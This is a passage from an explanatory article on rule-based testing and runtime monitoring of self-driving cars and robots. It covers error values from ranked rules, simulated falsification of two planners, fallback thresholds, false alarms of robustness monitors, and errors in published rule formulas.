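A drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With one rule at the top, one below it and two equal rules at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules has an error value of 9 out of a possible 14, or 0.64 after scaling to a maximum of 1. The error value doesn't measure how badly a rule is broken, so passing another car 1 cm too close counts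 the same as passing it 1 m too close.

Chang and colleagues wrote the scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that describes a traffic scene with ranges instead of fixed values. For example, one scene lets another car's speed vary from 7 to 10 m/s. The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, which the researchers selected from several thousand possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Half of them include a pedestrian. Another 27 recreate near-accidents from collision reports filed in California. A language model drafted these programs, and most needed only minor corrections by hand.

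The falsifier ran each scenario 30 times per planner in the MetaDrive simulator. It used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with AI components, and a multi-armed bandit method, which divides its attempts between settings that have caused violations and settings it has rarely tried. The two planners were a simple feedback controller that followed a given path and a policy trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

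| Scenarios | Planner | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, vehicles only | path-following | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| common, vehicles only | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| common, with a pedestrian | path-following | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| common, with a pedestrian | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| near-accident, vehicles only | path-following | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 |
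| near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | path-following | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The high failure rates are less serious than they look, because the rules include comfort and staying near the lane centre, so a failed run may be harmless. The error values are more informative. By that measure, PPO did slightly worse than the path-following planner in common scenarios but much better in near-accidents, possibly because a planner that follows a fixed path cannot swerve.

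The search also found different failures in the same scene. When an oncoming car turned left across an intersection, the tested car crashed into it in one run and avoided it by swerving off the road in another.

Chang and colleagues found that these two planners often break rules, but they did not compare their falsifier with random sampling, which might also have found the violations. Both planners are also much simpler than the software in a commercial self-driving car.

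The researchers checked the ranked rules against human judgement in a data set of 92 driving situations, where people had compared pairs of possible paths. The rules agreed with people's preferences about 81% of the time, which is close to the limit because the median annotator agreed with the group only about 84% of the time. Scoring clearance by the sum of all shortfalls, instead of by the worst one as ρ does, changed six of the rules' preferences and left the accuracy almost the same. Testing whether the car's centre, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences. For this data set, the choice of predicate mattered more than the choice between worst case and sum.

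### Acting on a shrinking margin

During operation, a monitor has to trigger a response, because it cannot look for a better scenario. The mildest is to log the event for engineers. A monitor can also warn a driver or operator, slow the machine down, or hand control to a simpler program. Hand-over is the basis of run-time assurance, which Ničković and Yamaguchi describe as a way to use components that nobody can fully verify. When the monitor detects a problem, a trusted fallback brings the system back to safe operation.

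The fallback needs time to work, so it has to start while ρ is still positive. Suppose a delivery robot must stay 1.5 m from people. It drives at 1 m/s while a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The monitor updates every 0.1 s, and the robot can stop in 0.5 s. The distance can shrink by 0.25 m before the next update. While the robot brakes, the person covers another 0.75 m and the robot 0.25 m. The threshold for starting the fallback must therefore be at least ρ = 1.25 m, which corresponds to a distance of 2.75 m from the person.

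With the same brakes, slowing the robot early to 0.5 m/s reduces this threshold to about 0.64 m. A supervisor can therefore slow the robot at a margin of 2 m and stop it only if the person keeps approaching. But if the person keeps walking toward the robot after it has stopped, ρ still becomes negative, so the rule is broken even though the robot did all it could.

For rules about the future, the engineer also has to decide which value triggers the response. Three seconds into the car-gap drive from the earlier sections, the gap has been 20, 14, 9 and 12 m, and the available values disagree:

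| Value the monitor uses at 3 s | Result (m) | Alarm below zero? |
|---|---|---|
| latest final value, two seconds late | 4 | no |
| lower end of the robust satisfaction interval | −10 | yes |
| conformal lower bound, 20% allowed failure probability | 1.2 | no |
| conformal lower bound, 10% allowed failure probability | −0.1 | yes |

The delayed value comes too late to help, because it shows a missed recovery only after the deadline has passed. The interval's lower end is −10 m from the start of the drive because the gap could always collapse later, so an alarm based on it would never stop. The conformal bound falls between these extremes, but its alarm depends on the failure probability the engineer allows.

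Hoxha and colleagues tested their two monitors on Waymo recordings. Suppose a robot slowed down whenever the better monitor failed to certify a rule as true. For a rule that held at 96% of instants, the monitor would have raised false alarms at about 13% of the instants when the rule held and missed about 32% of the instants when it was broken. For a rule that held at only 62% of instants, it would have missed 7% of the instants when the rule was broken but raised false alarms at about half of the instants when it held.

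For a rule that always held, the stronger guarantee would have raised the same monitor's false alarms from 3% to 36% of instants. Operators would probably soon stop using a monitor that made a robot slow down without cause for a third of its working day.

### Simulators, recordings and real machines

These false-alarm rates come from recorded traffic that the researchers redrew as images, so no car reacted to the monitor. The studies of ρ monitors differ mainly in how close they came to a working machine:

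| Source of the signals | Study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| simulated robots | Ničković and Yamaguchi | computing time per update |
| simulated aircraft and car | Lindemann and colleagues | how often the lower bound on ρ was correct |
| recorded highway traffic | Hekmatnejad and colleagues | violations of RSS rules |
| recorded traffic, redrawn as images | Hoxha and colleagues | certificates and missed violations |
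| recordings of real robot arms | Kapoor and colleagues | correct and false detections |

None of these studies used a ρ monitor to trigger a fallback on a physical vehicle or robot, so they provide no field data on false alarms per hour, the share of violations missed, or the delay between a problem and the response.

Ničković and Yamaguchi attached their monitors to two simulated robot systems without changing the robots' own programs. In the first, a robot's speed had to stay within 0.5 of the commanded speed. The second paired Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with an arm, with another robot. The two had to stay a minimum distance apart, and if they came close, the other robot had to move near a given location within a time limit.

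The printed formulas for these two rules contain mistakes. The first requires the distance between the robots to always be less than d, the opposite of the stated rule. With d = 1 m, robots 5 m apart would get ρ = −4 m, while robots 0.5 m apart would get +0.5 m. The second formula requires the wrong robot to go to the location. It also omits the absolute value, so a robot far away on one side of the location would satisfy it. The paper calls the formulas abstracted, and the mistakes may be only in the printed version. But a monitor would evaluate such formulas without reporting an error, and a fallback connected to the first one would act when the robots were safely apart.

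The same danger arises when a planner or controller uses ρ as its goal. Such planners are common, but they can be slow and unreliable. Zhao and colleagues simulated a rover that had to avoid 13 obstacles for ten seconds and be near a target in the last second. Two planners that sampled possible movements and included ρ in their objective succeeded in 55% and 60% of 20 trials. They took over 1,000 seconds of computing time per mission because ρ depends on the whole mission, so they had to simulate every candidate plan to the end at each of about 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues' own planner, which turns the formula into limits that change over time, succeeded in all 20 trials in about 18 seconds. They scored every planner with a separate program that computed ρ exactly. Such a check can catch a planner that simplifies the formula or miscalculates, but it cannot catch a mistake in the formula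 itself. If an engineer writes "less than" instead of "more than" in a rule about the distance between robots, the planner will drive the robots together and the monitor will report a large margin. A useful supervisor therefore needs at least one rule written independently of the planner's goal, such as a minimum distance measured by a separate sensor.
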